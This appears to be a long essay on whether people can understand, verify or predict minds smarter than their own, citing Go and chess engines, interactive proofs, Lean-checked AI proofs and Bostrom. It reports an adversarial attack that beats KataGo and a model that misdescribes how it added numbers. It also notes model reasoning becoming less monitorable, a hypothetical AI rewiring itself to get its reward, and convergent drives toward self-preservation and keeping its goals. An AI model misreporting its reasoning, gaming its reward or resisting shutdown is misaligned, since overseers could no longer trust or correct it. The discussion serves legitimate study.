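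Noam Chomsky had drawn a similar line in *Reflections on Language* (1975) between "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which they are not. He has often compared people to rats, which can learn to run many mazes but not one where the correct turn depends on prime numbers. His main argument is biological. The inborn structure that makes an embryo grow arms also prevents it from growing wings, and he thinks the inborn structure that lets children learn a language so quickly must likewise make other kinds of thought impossible. This makes some limit likely for any evolved brain, but it doesn't show where the limit lies or whether a superhuman mind's ideas would fall beyond it.

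Cognitive closure is compatible with Turing's results, since a clerk can follow a procedure without ever understanding its purpose. But it conflicts with Deutsch's claim about explanation.

In a 2022 essay excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute, the physicist David Wolpert considers questions that people can't even ask, let alone answer. He suspects that his dog can't imagine that the metal can holding its food is made from processed rocks, or that machines made from rocks draw the white lines in the sky. He wonders whether the dog could ever know that such ideas exist. Nobody can give an example of an idea that people can't conceive, so any case for such ideas has to be indirect.

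Wolpert's indirect case in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) rests partly on the energy that intelligence requires. A human brain uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy, and natural selection should not favor much more thinking than survival rewards. It would be a coincidence if a brain that evolved under that constraint could grasp everything. But people also prove theorems about infinite sets, which never helped their ancestors survive. Abilities that evolved for one purpose can evidently extend far beyond it.

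Another part applies a rule of succession, which estimates the next case from an unbroken run of earlier ones. Every other species seems to have ideas beyond its reach, so people should expect the same of themselves. In Laplace's version, if all n cases so far have been the same, the probability that the next one will be too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 99% after a hundred species. The formula assumes that the next case has no relevant difference from the earlier ones. Hanson argued that language makes people different, so citing more species without language doesn't answer him.

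Wolpert's direct criticism of language is therefore more important. He calls language "horribly limited" and also points to working memory, which can hold only a few items at once. Notation partly overcomes this limit. For example, a physicist can treat an electric field, which has a value at every point in space, as one object with one symbol. But someone has to invent each shortcut, and some ideas may have none small enough for a human brain. Neither Wolpert nor Hanson can show how common those ideas are.

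Vinge's remaining reasons came from the computer systems he saw engineers designing. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, he noted that processes in distributed systems are fluid. If some of these processes had human-level ability or more, he thought, "weird things" would happen to the idea of a self that persists over time. He expected styles of thought radically different from ours, and Hanson accepted in *Singularity* (1998) that this was possible. Vinge acknowledged that several of his points assumed superhuman minds would resemble distributed systems. If they do, words such as "it" and "wants" may fit them badly, which would make it harder to describe both what they do and how they think. He even thought it possible that people would not recognise such a mind as intelligent and would mistake it for a force of nature.

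Some people would answer that we could keep up by enhancing our own brains. But if a person has to become a very different being to understand a superhuman mind, then arguably the original person never understands it. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see the Singularity as a horizon that moves ahead of the traveller, but he compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could say that someone had merely enhanced the embryo, yet nobody would say that the embryo had come to understand childhood.

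### Checking an answer without understanding it

Someone who can't follow a greater mind's reasoning may still be able to check its answers. If it reports that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, a child can confirm this by multiplying, without knowing how it found the factors. Many claims have no known short check. Showing that White can force a win from some chess position, for instance, would require an answer to every possible defence.

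In the 1980s computer scientists found that a weak checker can verify many more claims by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. She repeats this twenty times. The friend will always answer correctly if the balls differ, but if they are identical he can only guess, and his chance of being right every time is less than one in a million. If he gets all twenty right, she can be almost certain that the balls differ in colour, even though she still can't see the difference.

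An interactive proof lets a verifier with modest computing power and a source of random numbers check a claim made by a prover with unlimited computing power. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai introduced a related form the same year. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with a probability of at least two thirds, but no prover, however capable, can convince it of a false claim with a probability above one third. Repeating the process can make the chance of error as small as needed.

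The verifier's time must be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The claims the verifier can check make up a class called IP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In *IP = PSPACE* (1992), Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. PSPACE includes the question of whether White can force a win within a given number of moves on an enlarged chessboard, as long as that number is polynomial in the board's size. A sufficiently powerful mind could therefore prove to a person with an ordinary computer that White can force such a win, even though the person could never search the game.

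Shamir's proof uses a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had developed for checking enormous sums. In a small example, the prover claims that g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y adds up to 10 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover and the checker use only remainders after division by the prime number 101.

1. The prover adds up the cases for y, leaves x open and sends the result, 4x + 3. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
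2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, at which 4x + 3 equals 23. The prover must now show that g(5, y) adds up to 23 over y = 0 and y = 1.
3. The prover sends 13y + 5. The verifier gets 5 and 18, which add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, at which 13y + 5 equals 96. The verifier then works out g(5, 7) directly and also gets 96, so she accepts the claim.

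A prover who falsely claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values of x, so the random choice would almost always leave the prover with another false claim to defend. At the end the verifier computes g herself, which exposes any claim that is still false. The prover's total chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 101. With a hundred variables the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier would need only a hundred such rounds.

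The guarantee covers only what happens inside the exchange. A dishonest superhuman prover might still fool the verifier by predicting her random numbers or tampering with her computer. The prover must also have worked out the answer, so a mind that played chess superbly by judgement alone might have no proof to give. Finally, people must state the claim exactly. They could in principle check a proof that a program with limited memory never sends a particular message, but to check a proof that it never harms anyone, they would first have to define "harm" mathematically.

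People can often test claims about the physical world by experiment, even when they can't follow the reasoning behind them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Similarly, people could confirm that a superhuman mind was able to cure a disease without understanding its method.

### Predicting a mind without sharing its experience

In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Bostrom distinguished comprehending a mind from predicting it. If people knew that a superintelligence would maximize pleasure in the universe, they could predict a good deal from this, although working out the best physical arrangement might be very hard. But they would have no idea what the resulting bliss felt like. In that sense, Bostrom wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He denied that this would prevent ordinary humans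 from usefully predicting many aspects of posthumans' behaviour, or even of their cognitive processes.

Another creature's experience can be inaccessible to people even if it is no more intelligent than they are. Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that complete knowledge of how bats navigate by echoes would not tell people what it is like to perceive the world that way. Biologists can nevertheless predict that a hunting bat will call faster as it closes in on an insect. The barrier Nagel described affects only the experiential part of cognitive character, and it limits people's understanding of a bat as much as their understanding of a superintelligence.

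In the interview that More quotes, Vinge said that as a novelist he had tried to imagine emotions that superhumans have and people lack, perhaps spread across several identities at once. A writer can name such an emotion and describe how a character who feels it behaves, but readers will not learn from this how it feels.

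## What have existing superhuman systems shown about understanding them?

Computers have been beating world champions at chess since 1997, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Players and mathematicians have tried hard to follow what these systems do. Their efforts are the closest thing we have to an experiment on whether people can understand a mind greater than their own, though each system so far is superhuman only in some fields.

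### Move 37 and what Go players learned

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals had long avoided such moves because they let the opponent take secure territory between the stone and the edge. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commenting live, said he couldn't tell whether the move was good or bad, and his fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, said it was not a human move and then called it beautiful. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match four games to one. Lee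 said afterwards that the move had convinced him the program was creative.

Commentators soon explained the move as giving up territory at the side for influence in the centre. Their explanation is weak evidence that they understood it, because someone who knows that a move came from a stronger player will look for reasons until they find some, and could probably do the same for a bad move. A better test is whether people can use the program's ideas in positions where they don't have its help.

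Go players have passed that test at least in part. Teachers used to warn students against invading a corner early at the "3-3 point", because the invader got a small territory while the opponent got a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo's successors invaded there early but left out an exchange of moves along the edge that people had always played, which strengthened the wall. Professionals could see the point of leaving it out, and the early invasion became common.

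In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman engine to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the engine's own choice. Professionals' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were better than earlier novelties.

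Some of this improvement may come from memorization. A professional can learn an engine's opening moves by heart, and those moves will score well when another engine evaluates them. But players also learned by exploring positions for themselves. From 2017, free programs let anyone enter a position, see the estimated chance of winning after each candidate move, and play out the alternatives to see what went wrong. Players could work out an explanation this way, even though the program didn't include one. Forecasters can't assume that a general superhuman mind would be as easy to question, or that its answers would be as easy to test.

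### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas inside a chess program instead of in its games. They chose AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself without any human games, and they wanted concepts that the program had and people lacked. Their method had four main steps:

1. When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of such lists, so that the product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present.
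2. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction that scored at least as high at every step of the chosen line: v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ. Of all the directions that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which keeps the concept simple.
3. They discarded concepts that contained nothing beyond what they could find in human games.
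4. They tried to teach the remaining concepts to another program that did not know them, and kept only those that helped it.

Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, were given puzzles based on the surviving concepts. In one puzzle, most players would capture on the king's side with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen to c1 and began regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The grandmasters first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

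Nobody put the concepts into words. The researchers relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples, so a player might learn to use an idea that nobody could state. That is still a kind of understanding, and much of human expertise is like this. But four players is a tiny sample, and some of the improvement may have come from learning what sort of puzzle the researchers tended to set.

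Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge beyond what people have, but not beyond what they can grasp. The evidence supports this only for the concepts they tested, because step 1 missed any concept that did not correspond to a single direction, and step 4 removed every concept that another program had failed to learn from examples. Most of the evaluation of the neural chess engine that Lin and colleagues examined remains untranslated, which suggests that these steps could have excluded a great deal of what AlphaZero knows.

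### Programs that overlook a surrounded group

Superhuman Go programs also make mistakes that a club player would not. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest engines. Their program lets KataGo encircle a small group of stones, then surrounds the encircling ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not especially good at Go otherwise.

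People could understand and use this trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against an engine, with no help from a computer during play. In a 2024 follow-up paper, the same group tested three defences for the engines. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers got past all three.

The most likely explanation is that KataGo learned a way of judging whether a group is in danger that works in nearly every position from normal games, but not the general rule that people use. Circular groups are rare in normal games. So a strong record does not show that a program's knowledge is organised like a strong human's, with advanced skills built on basic ones. Even the safest prediction about such programs, that they will beat people, assumes that their opponents play something like ordinary Go.

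This may not carry over to general systems. A system that can write and run code could explicitly count the empty points around a group instead of relying on a learned impression, but it would have to detect that counting was necessary.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Mathematics is a harder test than Go because a proof is supposed to show people why something is true. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model found arrangements that exceeded it, using methods that number theorists had developed for quite different purposes. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day that verified the proof and put it in terms their colleagues could use, but they first had to discuss,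 simplify and improve it. Experts could absorb the proof quickly once they had it, although nobody had found it in eighty years.

After that, proofs began to arrive faster than anyone could read them. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all from a model it had not released. Many came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does this by applying fixed rules of logic, and it does not assess whether an argument is interesting or even sensible.

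The kernel certifies that a particular statement follows from Lean's axioms, but people still have to check that it is the right statement. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false. Buzzard also looked at 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code and found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

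Even reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formally verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem from them.

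The kernel can also have bugs, and AI systems are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded to two rounds of such bugs in August. They now supply several independent checkers, since the same mistake is unlikely to appear in all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of these checkers and proved it consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. So people partly rely on AI to check AI, but older software can check the AI's proof.

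Like the interactive proofs described earlier, a certificate of this kind gives a weaker mind good grounds for believing a claim without showing why the claim is true. Mathematicians were already familiar with this. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had small doubts about one of his proofs and asked others to check it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

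### Proofs that nobody has explained yet

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of an error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. None of the three had a Lean proof. Seven weeks later, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collected widely varying reactions from mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs without Lean code would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them.

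Some of the confusion comes from poor presentation. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. In September it had also published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the paper and its Lean code contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem. But a mathematician who worked through the whole paper would understand a proof that the computer had not checked.

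The most extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in the library before the proof existed. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers had accepted every step.

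So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can say why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even Alpöge can describe only part of the argument. *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (Hindustan Times) outlines his account. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense.

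The evidence that humans are in the goldfish's position here is weaker than the proof's size suggests. Alpöge first said that a written version was over 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and said that the real figure was about 60,000 and that most of it was probably unnecessary. One reader would need more than sixteen years to read 60,000 pages at ten pages a day, but nobody had yet seriously tried to shorten the proof.

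The number of lines is also a poor guide to whether people can understand an argument. Earlier in the autumn, Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians have understood the proof since the 1990s, and Buzzard said they learned nothing about mathematics from the translation. If an argument people understand can fill 13 million lines, 17 million lines might also contain one they could come to understand.

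There are early signs that they will. Within two days, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explaining the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, maps the fields of mathematics the proof draws on and compares its approach to the brute-force search of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had predicted in March that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Zador is right, the method surprised people by how far it took familiar ideas, and its individual steps would be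 within human reach.

A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, describes how the number theorist Dongryul Kim used OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Kim said the proof had removed technical difficulties from his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. It had not yet passed review, so he was relying on it at some risk.

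### Reading the network directly

Researchers can also try to understand a system by examining its internal computation, and their clearest successes have been with very small systems. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, on which 10 plus 5 makes 3. The network had in effect turned each number into an angle and added the angles, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, a method nobody had taught it. Park points out that the researchers could decode it only because they already knew the relevant mathematics. If the network had used mathematics not yet invented, they would have seen a list of numbers with no obvious pattern.

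When asked how it reached an answer, a large model may describe a different method from the one it used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated roughly how large the answer was while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human texts and to do addition in some other way.

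Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more useful than an explanation given afterward, because the model uses it to reach its answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it was a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Outsiders often can't read this reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that, for the October manuscripts, OpenAI released shortened summaries of the reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of results.

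### The ideas that people fail to notice

In most of the encouraging examples, people recognised that the idea was good, and this selection can make superhuman ideas look easier to understand than they are. Suppose a machine has a hundred ideas better than any human's, and people could understand half of them. If people notice 90% of the ideas they can understand and 10% of the rest, they will notice 45 that they can understand and 5 that they can't. They would then conclude that people can understand 90% of superhuman ideas, when the true figure is 50%. These numbers are invented, but the bias will exist wherever ideas that people can't follow are easier to overlook.

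An objective test reduces this bias. Move 37 got attention because AlphaGo won, and the Riemann proof got attention because Lean's kernel accepted it. Without Lean, the proof's 60,000 unreadable pages would probably have been ignored. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. An editor who did this with every incomprehensible paper would nearly always be right, but would also reject a correct proof that was too hard to follow.

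OpenAI's selection creates a different bias. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The collection is therefore a poor guide to how often the model succeeds. But OpenAI does not seem to have selected for readability, so the results with valid Lean proofs are a fairer sample for testing whether people can understand such work than the concepts that survived Schut and colleagues' filters. Researchers could check in five years how many of these results mathematicians can explain to one another.

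Even a good record there would leave doubts about more general minds. One is that today's mathematical systems learned from human work, and a mind that had spent the equivalent of centuries developing its own concepts might be much harder to follow. 72news.ru quotes Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London as calling the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. AlphaZero is some evidence against this doubt, since it learned without human games and still arrived at many concepts that chess players already had. But chess leaves less room for strange ideas than the world does.

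The other doubt is whether people could test a superhuman mind's advice in most fields. Every game of Go ends with a winner, and the kernel can now check formal proofs in mathematics. Most advice about medicine, business or government can't be tested as quickly or as clearly. If a superhuman mind recommended a policy for reasons nobody could follow, and the benefits took twenty years to appear, most people would probably think it was a mistake, as the commentator in Seoul did with move 37.

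## What can be predicted about a smarter agent when its choices cannot?

A spectator in Seoul who had no idea where AlphaGo would play on move 37 could still have bet sensibly on AlphaGo to win. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty": as an agent becomes more capable, a forecaster grows less sure of its actions and more sure of their result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference website about AI and mathematics, presents the idea as an alternative to the claim that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. The idea works very well for chess. Outside games it depends on several conditions, and the hardest to meet is knowing what the agent is trying to do.

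### Surprising moves, expected results

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if the friend started from another district and took completely different roads. People usually predict a process by working forward from the present step by step. Here the forecaster can predict the outcome without knowing the steps or the starting point, but he must know that the driver wants to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

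One commenter on the essay saw nothing strange in this, because every control system works the same way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict tomorrow's room temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The heating adjusts to these disturbances to keep the room at 20°C. The comparison is good, and it also shows how such predictions fail, since a heater that is too small will run all night in severe cold without reaching 20°C.

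Another commenter pointed out that people can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. But someone who knew the probability of every bounce could work out from those probabilities alone that the ball would reach the bottom, whereas knowing the probability of a chess player's every move is not enough to predict that the player will win.

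Arbital shows this with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move by Deep Blue, a forecaster assigns a probability to each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The forecaster therefore assigns the same probabilities to either program's next move, yet she should expect Deep Blue to play far better.

Suppose a chess player facing Deep Blue always puts 5% on moves that look like blunders, in case it has seen something she hasn't. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using her probabilities, has a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, chance of playing at least one such move over forty moves, and most of them will be real blunders. Deep Blue plays such a move only when its search has rated it above every alternative. So a move she thought unlikely should make her expect to lose sooner if Deep Blue played it, but to win sooner if RandomBlue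 did.

Her two forecasts can differ only because she can't calculate where every move leads. With unlimited computing power, she would know which odd-looking moves were good and would put no probability on the bad ones. Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) is about this combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. Yampolskiy quotes his remark that the unpredictability of intelligence is creative, unlike the "noisy unpredictability of a random number generator".

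### What a chess rating predicts

The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess turns this kind of belief into numbers. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| A's rating lead | A's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
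| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A forecaster can't tell from an expected score which moves a player will make. Because ratings are based only on results, two players with the same rating may play in completely different ways, and a forecaster who knows only their ratings will make the same prediction for both.

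Each 400-point rating gap multiplies the ratio of expected scores by ten. If A is rated 400 above B and B is rated 400 above C, the formula predicts that A will score a hundred points for every one C scores, even if A and C have never played. This lets a forecaster predict games between players far apart in strength, but it assumes that strength is a single quantity. That assumption fails for the program that beat KataGo by exploiting its blind spot. Amateurs could easily beat that program, and KataGo would crush those amateurs in ordinary games, so no three ratings fit all of these results.

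Ratings also need a large record of games. There is no such record for contests between superhuman minds and governments, so the chess formula cannot support a prediction that a superhuman mind would outmanoeuvre a government. The prediction may still be right, but it has to be supported by other reasons.

### Efficiency relative to a forecaster

A rating compares two players. To predict an agent's choices in a new situation, a forecaster also needs some idea of how good those choices will be. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a standard that depends on who is making the forecast. An agent is efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't systematically predict its errors there. The definition has a part for beliefs and a part for actions:

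- **Epistemic efficiency:** you can't predict the direction in which the agent's estimates will be wrong.
- **Instrumental efficiency:** you can't think of a strategy that would serve the agent's own goals better than the one it chooses.

An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if you had a good reason to think its estimate was 10% too high, it could use that reason to correct the estimate. The share prices of large companies come close to this standard. They often turn out to have been wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which will rise or fall by 10% in the next month.

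The idea is most useful for rejecting bad predictions. Suppose someone claims that a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would carry out plan X, and you can see that plan Y would make more. You can conclude that the machine probably wouldn't choose X, and that if it did, either X is better than you thought or Y is worse. It might not choose Y either, since it might find a third plan better than both. This reasoning rules out many science fiction plots in which a brilliant machine loses because it overlooks something obvious to the audience.

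Efficiency is a strong assumption, though. According to Arbital, no known agent is instrumentally efficient relative to all of humanity except in very limited domains. An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, but Arbital did not extend this to grandmasters with hours to think. Companies are far from efficient, even though they employ many clever people. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that he was a bad choice but had no way to profit by replacing him.

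One commenter there objected that hardly anything of interest depends on efficiency, because a system could transform the economy or be dangerous while being worse than people at some things. The reply conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less.

Another commenter tried to prove that every superintelligence must be efficient. The commenter argued that it would correct any bias it knew about and would predict its own errors better than people could, so people could never predict an error it had not already corrected. KataGo is a problem for this proof, since Kellin Pelrine could predict that it would misjudge encircled groups. A system can be better than people overall at finding its own errors and still miss some that a person can find. A general system that studied its own losses might close such gaps.

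### When the better player doesn't win

In some games, skill beyond a certain level makes no difference. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the right replies. A perfect player's moves are also fairly easy to predict in tic-tac-toe, which is why Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits its claim about unpredictable moves to domains too complicated for perfect play.

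Ceilings also exist in games that people find hard. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no future mind will beat their program from the normal starting position. Nobody has solved chess, but the best engines draw so often from the normal position that organisers of engine tournaments make them start from lopsided ones. An engine far stronger than Stockfish would beat people no more reliably than Stockfish does, and it might score only slightly better against Stockfish than today's rival engines do. Extra skill would help just as little in some practical tasks.

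A large enough handicap can also outweigh skill, and chess players have measured this by removing pieces from the stronger side. In January 2016 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the best players in the world, by 2½ to 1½ while giving him small advantages such as an extra pawn or several free moves. In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without one of its knights.

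The Elo formula gives a rough value for that knight. A score of 5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 5, or about 280 points. Smerdon was rated around 2,500 and Komodo around 3,400 on a somewhat different scale, so without the handicap he would have been perhaps 900 points behind. The knight was therefore worth roughly 1,200 points. Six games are too few for a precise figure, but they show that a person can beat a much stronger player with a big enough head start.

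Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project have since built versions specifically for odds games, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games while starting a knight down, so a knight is not a safe head start against every engine. Other versions start without a rook or even the queen and still beat many strong club players at blitz. Ordinary engines choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, which works poorly when winning depends on the opponent's mistakes. The odds versions are designed for opponents who make mistakes, so they avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated. People do better with more time to think, and a player missing a knight would almost certainly lose against perfect play. But the size of a safe head start depends on the opponent, and people found out how much they needed against these engines only by playing them.

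### Uncertainty about the goal

Skill makes a result predictable only if the forecaster knows what the agent is aiming for. Suppose a chess engine would score 0.99 against you if it played to win and 0.01 if it played to lose. If you think the two goals are equally likely, you should expect it to score 0.5, the same as a player of your own strength. A stronger engine would be no easier to predict, because it would be better at both winning and losing. Greater capability makes the outcome depend more on the agent's goal, which the forecaster still doesn't know.

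People may also misread an agent's goal after watching it for years. In *Predictions from Philosophy*, Bostrom (1997) imagined a superintelligence that fully understands and controls its own machinery. Its makers promise it pleasure if it solves a hard physics problem. At first it might work on the problem. But if it wants the pleasure, it would do much better to rewire itself to switch the pleasure on directly, and it would then lose interest in physics. Bostrom concluded that such a system would need a goal in the outside world, such as solving the problem itself. Until the system can rewire itself, it might behave the same way whether it wants the reward or the solution.

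In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If so, nobody can infer a mind's goals from its intelligence alone. He suggested three other sources of evidence about them.

One way to predict what a smarter agent will pursue is to look at its design. If its makers tried to give it a particular goal and were competent enough to succeed, it will pursue that goal, just as Stockfish plays to win at chess. If they trained it instead of writing its goals down, the forecaster has to judge both what they intended and whether the training worked.

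Inheritance may also help forecasters predict an agent's motives. A digital mind copied from a particular human brain might keep that person's motives, at least until somebody altered it. Bostrom warned that copying errors or later enhancements could corrupt those motives. AI models that learn from human writing may inherit something from people too, but learning to produce such writing is different from acquiring human motives.

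The remaining source is "convergent instrumental reasons", which would apply even if the forecaster knew neither the designers nor the goal, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and more resources. An agent that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to plant forests could both use more money, and neither would achieve much if it were switched off.

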